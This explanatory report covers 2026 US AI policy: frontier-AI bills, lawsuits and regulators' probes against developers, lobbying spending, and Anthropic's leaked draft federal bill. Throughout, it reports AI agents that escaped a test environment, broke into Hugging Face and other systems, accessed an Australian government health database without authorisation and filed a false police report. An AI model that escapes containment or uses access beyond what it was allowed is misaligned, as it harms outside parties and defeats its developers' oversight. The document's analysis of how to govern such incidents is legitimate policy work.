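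The September warnings and the elections came too late to explain the July changes, and the break-in came barely early enough. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes the Republican sponsor Erin Houchin as saying that "just this week" an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment. The sponsors could use the incident to promote the bill, but they had very little time to rewrite it. They had, however, been receiving criticism since June. Scott Peters, another sponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill, and Trahan later said, in a statement available from Capitol Releases, that her office had taken the objections of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, seriously. Open letters had little direct influence on the July changes. The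 most likely cause is organised lobbying by people who wanted tougher rules, some of whom also warn of catastrophe.

The elections seem the best explanation for the decision to let states keep stronger laws. In mid-September, after the break-in and the first insider warnings, Senate negotiators were still planning to override state laws. Trahan's update appeared 16 days after the elections. A Democrat who needs Republican votes has a reason to agree to override state laws, but that reason is weaker once Democrats are about to choose which bills get a vote. Obernolte's absence from the new version also suggests that keeping state laws loses some Republican support.

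But the elections can't be the whole explanation. Maloy is a Republican and supports the floor because it "leaves room for Utah and other states". The sponsors of SAFE AI probably needed more than 16 days to agree on sweeping legislation, so they probably started before anyone knew the results, though they could have anticipated them from the polls. The safety and consumer groups had also asked for this kind of floor in September.

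The warnings' influence is clearest in the SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of development. Beyer cites both "recent AI incidents" and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". An incident like the Hugging Face break-in is a good reason for better security and faster reporting, but it doesn't obviously justify a rule about how fast capabilities may grow. The laboratories' employees asked for a slowdown in July, and Amodei asked for one in September. The Act would also place government evaluators inside companies, a provision that seems to have grown out of a voluntary promise Anthropic and OpenAI made the same month to host similar evaluators.

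AI was rarely the main campaign issue, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), and polling that put it last among voters' reasons supports this, so the elections shouldn't be read as a vote on any of this. Senator Bernie Sanders disagrees, and told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Data centres may explain the difference, since candidates who attacked them were in one sense talking about AI. Either way, voters who were mostly thinking about something else have changed which AI bills can get a hearing, which largely fits the little-effect view.

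Investors seem to have noticed, as Smith reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the elections. The market critics would have expected the largest companies' shares to rise. The fall is only weak evidence against their view, because a Democratic Congress could also mean higher taxes and fewer data centres, and because Apple's shares fell too, though it isn't known for its frontier models.

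### What happens to the bills now

The White House deadlines are the main thing the executive branch has added since November. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) confirms that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. By then we should at least know whether all six companies have hired an auditor.

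Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control which bills reach the floor of each chamber. They will still need 60 votes to get most bills through the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The three new bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on SAFE AI.

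Even if the SAFE AI draft passed quickly, most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Trump signed it in March 2027, developers would have until September 2028 to comply. Until then, most of the binding rules would have to come from California, New York and Illinois, so whether a federal law preempts those states' rules could matter more at first than anything it adds.

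## What courts and investigators have made developers answer for

While members of Congress were drafting and revising bills, authors, bereaved parents and attorneys general sued AI developers under laws that mostly predate the technology. The last column of the table covers only warnings of catastrophe, because nearly every plaintiff accuses a developer of ignoring some kind of danger.

| Case | Claim | Latest reported stage | Money | Part played by catastrophe warnings |
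|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Copying pirated books | Settled in 2025 | $1.5 billion | None |
| *New York Times v. OpenAI* | Copying news articles | A judge let the main claims proceed in 2025 | None reported | None |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A chatbot's part in a 14-year-old's suicide | Settled in January 2026 | Undisclosed | None apparent |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and dozens of later suits | ChatGPT's part in suicides and other injuries | No verdict reported | None reported | Little or none |
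| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Abandoning OpenAI's original purpose | Jury rejected the suit in May 2026 | None | Background only |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Deception, negligence and a defective product | Filed in June 2026 | None reported | None apparent |
| Chatbot subscribers v. four developers | An illegal agreement to slow AI down | Filed in September 2026 | None reported | Calls for a slowdown are the alleged offence |
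| Eight states v. OpenAI | Deceiving and endangering consumers | Filed in October 2026 | None reported | A minor part, in Idaho's suit |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Unfair business practices | Filed in November 2026 | The plaintiffs want an order, not money | The main evidence |
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair business practices and public nuisance | Filed in November 2026 | None reported | Supporting evidence |

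All the suits that use the warnings were filed in September 2026 or later, and no court seems to have ruled on that use yet. The only known payments come from cases in which the warnings played no part. This fits the view that the warnings have little effect, though suits filed this autumn have hardly had time to produce any other result.

### Pirated books and injured chatbot users

In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of books from pirate websites. American copyright law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per work, with the top of the range for deliberate copying, and authors don't have to prove they lost sales. With about 500,000 books at issue, Anthropic could have owed between $375 million and $75 billion. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement is 1,500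 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, but it concerns how Anthropic got the books and doesn't limit what its models do.

Sustainable Tech Partner's *Generative AI Lawsuit Timeline* records that the lawyers asked for $300 million of the fund, which would leave about $2,400 a book. Six writers who wanted more, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued Anthropic and five other companies, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money*. Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) reports that the publisher of the "Chicken Soup for the Soul" books also opted out and sued most of the industry.

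Chatbot-injury cases are harder to win, because the plaintiff has to show that a conversation caused a death or an injury. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI chatbots, after her son Sewell died by suicide. In May 2025 a judge let the case go ahead and treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company and Google, a co-defendant, later settled with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The families presumably got some money, but a confidential settlement gives the public no account of what the company did, so it provides only partial accountability in Bovens's sense.

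The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits followed in November, according to Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025), and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) counts dozens by October 2026. By then, governments had also sued. Florida's suit, the first by a state, has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability. It cites Raine's death and a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Florida Attorney General also wants the court to hold OpenAI CEO Sam Altman personally liable.

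On 14 October 2026 eight more states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, sued OpenAI. They mostly accuse it of harming teenagers and vulnerable adults and misleading people about its safety testing, but they also mention the agents that hacked other companies. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes a sentence in which Idaho's lawyers list dead relatives, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". This is awkward for the diversion critics, since Idaho evidently saw no need to choose between harm to children and the risk of catastrophe.

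### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly because he feared what advanced AI might do under a single company's control. He later sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for $150 billion over OpenAI's shift away from the non-profit model. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Extinction risk was only indirectly relevant to this case. It helped explain what the founders thought they were protecting people from, but the dispute was about whether OpenAI had wronged Musk by changing its structure. Jurors could decide that without forming an opinion on whether AI might kill everyone, so the verdict is poor evidence of how courts will treat warnings of catastrophe.

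### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most injury suits rest on negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. Suppose that Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence over the July break-in. It would have to prove four things:

- **Duty.** OpenAI owed Hugging Face reasonable care. People generally owe this to anyone they could foreseeably hurt, though courts are stricter when the loss is purely financial.
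- **Breach.** OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- **Causation.** Reasonable care would have prevented the break-in, and a break-in was the sort of harm that made the conduct careless.
- **Damage.** Hugging Face actually lost something.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, offered a formula for negligence. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the expected damage it prevented. Suppose that monitoring a hacking test round the clock costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million break-in from 10% to 1%. The monitoring prevents $4.5 million of expected damage (9% of $50 million), so a company that skips it is negligent under this formula.

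Jurors rarely have such exact figures. They have to judge what the company knew or should have known. If a developer has publicly said that an accident is likely, it will find it hard to argue later that the risk seemed negligible.

Foreseeability matters even more if a criminal does the damage. When a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the developer can argue that the terrorist's decision broke the chain of causation. American courts often accept that argument, but usually reject it if the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. Frontier developers have warned for years that terrorists might use their models this way.

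*Product liability* can apply even to a careful company if its product was defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings. It fits cases about chatbots better than the Hugging Face break-in, because there OpenAI was testing experimental models that it had not sold to anyone.

### Warnings as evidence against developers

The California Attorney General's Office is suing OpenAI for unfair practices and public nuisance, not negligence, but its lawyers rely heavily on foreseeability. They point out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and allege that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped the test environment. They also quote current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Early in the same document, they dismiss the idea of rogue AI as science fiction,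 so their case is that the danger is real and that people at OpenAI are to blame for it.

The old warnings about cyberattacks are the better evidence, because a plaintiff has to show that the company could foresee roughly the kind of harm that happened. To prove that a company foresaw a teenager's suicide, an engineer's memo saying that the chatbot was encouraging suicidal users would help far more than a prediction that AI will exterminate humanity. Internal warnings are also harder to dismiss as publicity. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, those warnings could help a plaintiff more than all the open letters published since 2023.

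The four nonprofits rely much more heavily on public statements. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask a San Francisco court to freeze development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They list predictions by the companies' leaders and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also list recent incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online. Both groups work mostly on present harms, but in this case they also use warnings of extinction.

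The quotations vary in quality. Google DeepMind's research paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" is a considered statement by a defendant. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, years before he started xAI. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" covers more than extinction. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but there would be great companies in the meantime. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, in Scientific American, quotes the same remark, but its writer, who is also suing OpenAI, concedes that Altman was probably joking.

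Courts normally exclude hearsay, which means statements made outside court and offered as proof that they are true. A defendant's own statements are an exception, so plaintiffs can probably use what a chief executive said about the company's work. It is less certain that they can use employees' posts. Federal rules admit what employees say about their jobs while they still hold them, but California's rule mostly covers people with authority to speak for the company. Both California and the nonprofits are suing in state court. Even if the hearsay rule allows a statement, a judge can exclude it for being likely to prejudice jurors more than it would help them decide the case. That is a serious possibility for talk of human extinction in a case about one teenager.

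Using warnings as evidence could also discourage people from giving them. A company's lawyers may tell staff to stop putting probabilities in writing, and legislators and outside researchers would then learn less. For a similar reason, American courts generally don't let a customer who falls on a shop's broken stair use the later repair to prove negligence, because owners might otherwise leave stairs broken. No such rule protects a company that warns people about its own technology.

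### When a warning helps the company

Anthropic warned investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Under American securities law, investors can sue if a company sells shares using a document that hides an important risk. The warning would make it hard for an investor who lost money after an AI disaster to claim that Anthropic had hidden the risk.

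But anyone can read a disclosure to investors. In an amended prospectus filed on 10 November, Anthropic said that a catastrophic incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The nonprofits quoted this warning in the complaint they filed two days later.

The defence is weaker against customers and weakest against bystanders. A useful product warning, such as a label against mixing bleach with ammonia, identifies a specific danger and how to avoid it. An essay about superintelligence gives no such guidance to the parent of a teenage ChatGPT user. Hugging Face, a bystander, had not agreed to any risk and could not have avoided one by reading OpenAI's publications.

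Warnings might help a developer more against a charge of deception, since a company that has called its technology dangerous can argue that it didn't hide the danger. The states respond that OpenAI assured people that it tested ChatGPT properly. If that assurance was false, a general warning about AI wouldn't correct it.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they allege that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors.

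The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake less, customers pay more for bread. Subscribers can similarly argue that when companies agree to improve their chatbots more slowly, customers pay the same price for a worse product. Plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers each overpaid $2 a month for six months, they would have lost $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

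The subscribers' main difficulty is proving that the companies had an agreement. Competitors may reach the same decision separately, and an executive who praises a rival's essay has not promised to do anything. The companies' best defence may therefore be that they all remained free to race ahead, which is also what critics of voluntary promises complain about.

Companies can usually ask the government for restrictions legally, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law doesn't punish lobbying. A private agreement between companies is much riskier. In 1978 the Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. This risk explains why Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to hold safety talks. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

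Wimbish and Dayen (2026) share some of the subscribers' suspicion. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, they point to signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a self-regulatory standards body, and call this "cartelization". They also suggest that the companies may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so fast. It would probably be legal for a standards body to compare methods for testing models, but probably not to tell members when they may release them.

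Companies can abuse standards bodies to block competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of an American fire-safety association and voted down a standard that would have approved plastic pipe. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but it also competed with their product. The Supreme Court later refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying. An AI safety standard that ruled out open-source models would raise the same question of whether its supporters were trying to limit competition.

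If the court declines to dismiss the subscribers' suit, the companies may have to hand over internal messages about the slowdown. Unlike public statements, those messages could show whether executives privately talked about extinction or mostly about costs.

### What investigators have asked

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI within two days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hawley cited warnings from Coxon and Evan Hubinger, and asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Hawley also complained that OpenAI had given outside investigators too little access. He wanted OpenAI to answer 16 questions by 1 October (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

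The warnings probably affected when Hawley acted. The break-in had been public since July, although he also had new material from OpenAI's technical report and an independent one, both published in late August. His letter pressured OpenAI to explain itself, but a senator can't fine a company or order it to change a test.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has firmer powers and can act against business practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The marketing material matters because investigators can compare it with what the companies' engineers were writing at the time. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to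 enforce the demand.

These demands have more to do with the incidents than with the warnings. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC opened its inquiry in the summer, and insiders did not begin predicting extinction until September.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. Anthropic had told the investors it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thinks the demand appears to confirm this. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the White House task force on AI, and the administration dislikes Amodei's warnings, so executives who warn of catastrophe might reasonably worry that officials will use consumer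 law to punish them. The evidence for this is weak, since OpenAI received the same kind of document demand and people at other AI companies have also received demands to testify.

California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. OpenAI's side has not yet come out in court, but if California is right, even a large state with subpoena power has struggled to find out how often a developer lost control of its models.

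### Challenges to state AI laws

Companies also sue to overturn AI laws, most often by arguing that the laws violate freedom of speech. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, sued over a New York law against using AI to coordinate rents. According to Tech Policy Press, the company argued that its recommendations are protected speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one on free-speech grounds and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that shields online platforms.

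A 2024 ruling is more relevant to frontier developers. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. X sued, and a federal appeals court found that the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions on contentious subjects. A developer could make the same argument against a law requiring it to publish its views on catastrophic risk. The state would reply that a safety plan describes how a company tests its own product, which is closer to a food label than to an opinion on hate speech.

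No developer seems to have tried this argument against SB 53. The law costs large companies little, and a company that has called for safety rules would look foolish challenging such a mild one. That could change if AB 1 passes with its provisions for inspectors and emergency orders, or if the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws decides to sue. Rules about hacking and containment may be easier to defend than rules about what chatbots say, because breaking into a computer isn't speech.

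### Would existing law be enough?

Wimbish and Dayen describe the reaction to Coxon's statement as "mass panic" and ask why Congress doesn't simply use the laws it already has. Results under existing laws support their argument. Copyright law has cost Anthropic far more than any AI statute has cost anyone. California's old unfair competition law applied to the Hugging Face break-in, while SB 53 did not. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of cases over teenagers' addiction to social media, which states had brought mostly under general consumer protection laws.

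The Meta cases also show how slowly litigation works. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, after children had been using Instagram for a decade, and reaching a settlement took about three more years. The safety measures Meta accepted applied only to Meta. OpenAI now says it wants rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company", according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). That position is convenient for a defendant, but OpenAI has a fair point, because a lawsuit can't set rules for the whole industry.

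Damages also deter a company too little when the possible harm exceeds everything it owns. Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only the $2 trillion it has, so its expected loss is $20 billion. Its shareholders would rather not pay $50 billion for a precaution that removes the risk, even though it would save the public $100 billion in expected damage. Compulsory insurance would normally help to correct this, but Anthropic doubts that insurers could cover a catastrophe.

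Courts can sometimes apply existing law before anyone is hurt, and the nonprofits' suit is the boldest attempt to get them to do it. The plaintiffs object to five practices, including the development of artificial general intelligence and of AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No American statute clearly forbids either. Under the unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, which the attorney general doesn't have to do. California judges can also decline cases that would require them to make complicated policy. Granting the freeze would impose something close to the moratorium that signatories of the pause letter requested in 2023. The judge seems more likely to tell the plaintiffs to take the matter to the legislature.

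## What developers lobby for and spend

If a judge does send the nonprofits to the legislature, they will find that developers already spend millions of dollars a year lobbying it. Lobbying laws make companies report some of this spending. The reported totals have risen quickly, but they don't show whether a company wanted a law to be stricter or weaker, which is what the three views disagree about. To learn that, we have to look at letters, testimony, public statements and the occasional leak.

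### What a lobbying report contains

A company that employs lobbyists in Washington must file a federal report every quarter. It estimates its spending to the nearest $10,000 and lists the issues its lobbyists raised, with bill numbers where practical. It also names the lobbyists and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. The table summarizes Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026, using details from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

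| Item | Anthropic, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spending | $1.97 million |
| Issues | Export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among others |
| Contacts | Both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, among others |
| Spending on each issue | The law doesn't require it |
| Position on each issue | The law doesn't require it |

A company that lobbies on "AI safety standards" could be arguing for or against strict audits. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and the public learned its contents from a leak.

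First-quarter lobbying reports covered many subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic listed its dispute with the Pentagon, energy infrastructure and permitting. OpenAI listed copyright, cybersecurity and cloud computing. Meta listed privacy, encryption and bills on children's online safety, and Microsoft listed tax and software patents. Most of this is ordinary business, so we can't treat a company's whole lobbying budget as money spent on catastrophic risk. Diversion critics expect large companies to fight bills on present harms, and Meta's interest in the children's bills fits that, but its report doesn't show what Meta asked for.

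California and the European Union have their own registers, which have similar gaps.

| Register | Spending | Subjects | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Every quarter | Issues, and bills where practicable | Not required |
| California | Every quarter | Bills by number, and state agencies | Not required |
| European Union | Every year, as a range | EU laws and policies | Not required |

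In California's legislature, committee staff list a bill's registered supporters and opponents in their published analyses. The European Commission publishes most of the written comments it receives in public consultations. Neither source covers what lobbyists say in private meetings.

The federal reports also leave out testimony at public hearings, grants to think tanks and most advertising aimed at voters. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying doesn't have to register. A chief executive who meets senators twice a year could therefore be missing from the company's report but have more influence than anyone named in it.

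### Why the totals do not show direction

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

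These figures are inexact. If $7.5 million was a 23% increase, the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But The Next Web's figures for that quarter ($1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and $1.25 million for Nvidia) total only $4.4 million. The watchdog may have added the reports that outside lobbying firms file about their clients. If so, it may have counted some money twice, since a company's own figure is supposed to include what it pays those firms. Spending clearly rises in both sets of figures.

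The three companies also aren't the biggest spenders. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) names Microsoft, Meta and Google as the leading spenders.

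The Project On Government Oversight reports that some companies favour more oversight. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstates the case when he says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The $7.5 million total also includes money that two of the three companies spent working against each other on export controls. Nvidia wants to sell its chips abroad and has lobbied on changes to the export rules. Anthropic has also lobbied on export controls, but it wants tighter limits on Nvidia's chips.

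The rise in spending could also have several causes. Anthropic spent only $210,000 in 2023, its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. It has since gained many more reasons to lobby, including a fight with the Pentagon, export controls on its own models and a planned sale of shares. The September warnings came too late to explain much of the increase, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already set spending records in the second quarter.

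### What companies said about each bill

The next table draws on letters, testimony and public statements. A dash means that the company took no clear public position of its own.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead, then in 2026 called for a stronger law | Endorsed | Called it a positive step after the governor signed it |
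| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the weakened version | Criticised the first version, then supported the weakened one | – |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default, later signed the code | Signed the code | Refused to sign the code |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Supported | Opposed | – |

Nvidia isn't in the table because it sells chips to developers and has lobbied mostly on export rules, which directly affect its sales.

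OpenAI's record is the hardest to summarise because the company changed its position on SB 53 after the Hugging Face break-in. It may have learned from the incident, or it may have expected tougher rules anyway and wanted them to apply to its competitors too, or both.

Anthropic encouraged California to pass SB 53, and has usually been more willing than its rivals to accept state rules. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a similar split over a Massachusetts bill that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic presumably favours the bill more than Google and OpenAI do, since it has proposed independent evaluation itself.

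The table gives little support to the market critics, who expect a leading company to oppose exemptions for smaller rivals. Anthropic objected to the first RAISE bill partly because fines might hurt smaller companies, and OpenAI made a similar point about SB 53. These objections don't prove generosity, since large companies find it useful to present small ones as sympathetic victims, but a company trying to drive start-ups out of the market would not normally ask legislators to spare them.

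### The Illinois liability proposal

Illinois SB 3444 would have limited developers' liability for "critical harms", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It would have protected a frontier developer that published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, arguing that it focused on the most serious risks and avoided a patchwork of state rules.

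Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because the victim has to show that the company knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a safety test, and its model then helps someone poison a city's water. If one person dies, the family can sue for negligence. But if 500 people die, the harm is "critical" and SB 3444 would require the families to prove recklessness, so the developer could owe less for the larger disaster.

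This is probably the best evidence in any company's public record for the critics who call catastrophe warnings a diversion. OpenAI's leaders had warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the company then backed a bill that would have made it harder to collect damages for such a catastrophe from developers that published reports. However, this is evidence about only one company, and Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe at least as prominently, opposed the bill. Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, in mid-2026.

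### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal legislation. Quartz (2026) reports that it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would have to give independent evaluators their models, and the government could block or delay dangerous releases. Amodei wrote that any preemption of state laws should be "surgical".

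On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals and called them "sensible policies" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Many safety advocates were furious. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

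Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic took the numbers from California law, but California uses them mainly to determine which risks a company has to describe and report, rather than which models the government can block.

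Officials could act on a risk of deaths, before anyone had died. But none of the incidents developers disclosed over the summer seems to have caused harm on that scale. After the Hugging Face break-in, officials would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for an order. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Calvin complained that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. This may matter less than it seems, because the department would surely raise that harm itself. Delay is the larger problem, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*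 (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that officials should be able to stop a dangerous model first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. They could certify themselves as qualified, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

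The payment rule would not prevent this. Suppose an evaluator charges a developer $3 million a year. If it writes a critical report, it still gets this year's fee, but the developer can hire someone else next year. An evaluator that expected to keep the contract for five years would be risking $12 million by being strict. A licence that the government could revoke would give it a reason to be strict, and the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers of the largest developers to hold one.

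**State laws.** The draft would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That restriction might well have ended the nonprofits' suit in San Francisco, which asks a state court for this kind of order.

Hashim points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. With the state laws gone, only Congress could make the rules stricter, and Congress has yet to pass any. But the draft had better provisions than the July version of the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, and it protected whistleblowers.

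### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. Cimino also said the thresholds could change. The power to block models needed safeguards against abuse, Cimino wrote, but the bar should not be so high that officials never use it. Cimino compared the power to emergency orders on workplace safety and dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those orders address ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

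Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's account, in which the draft bars every other "department, agency, or officer" from suspending a model. Anthropic's lawyers may distinguish suspending a model from restricting its export, but a judge might not accept that distinction.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that the team had gone beyond its task. Amodei also admitted not having read the text. That may be true, but it is an odd defence for a company that has asked the public to trust its judgement on this subject. It also fits poorly with the spokesperson's statement in October that the bill represented the company's proposals.

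Anthropic had a particular reason to fear broad government powers. Over the summer, export controls had forced it to shut down two of its most advanced models, after what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls" with officials. A company in that position could sincerely want rules against catastrophe and also want a judge to be able to check the White House's power over it. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

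The leak shows what a company asked for in private, the sort of evidence that could support a charge of regulatory capture. It supports the diversion critics more than the market critics. The draft would have imposed fairly weak federal duties and removed stronger state ones, but nothing in it seems designed to burden start-ups, and the June framework would have exempted most of them.

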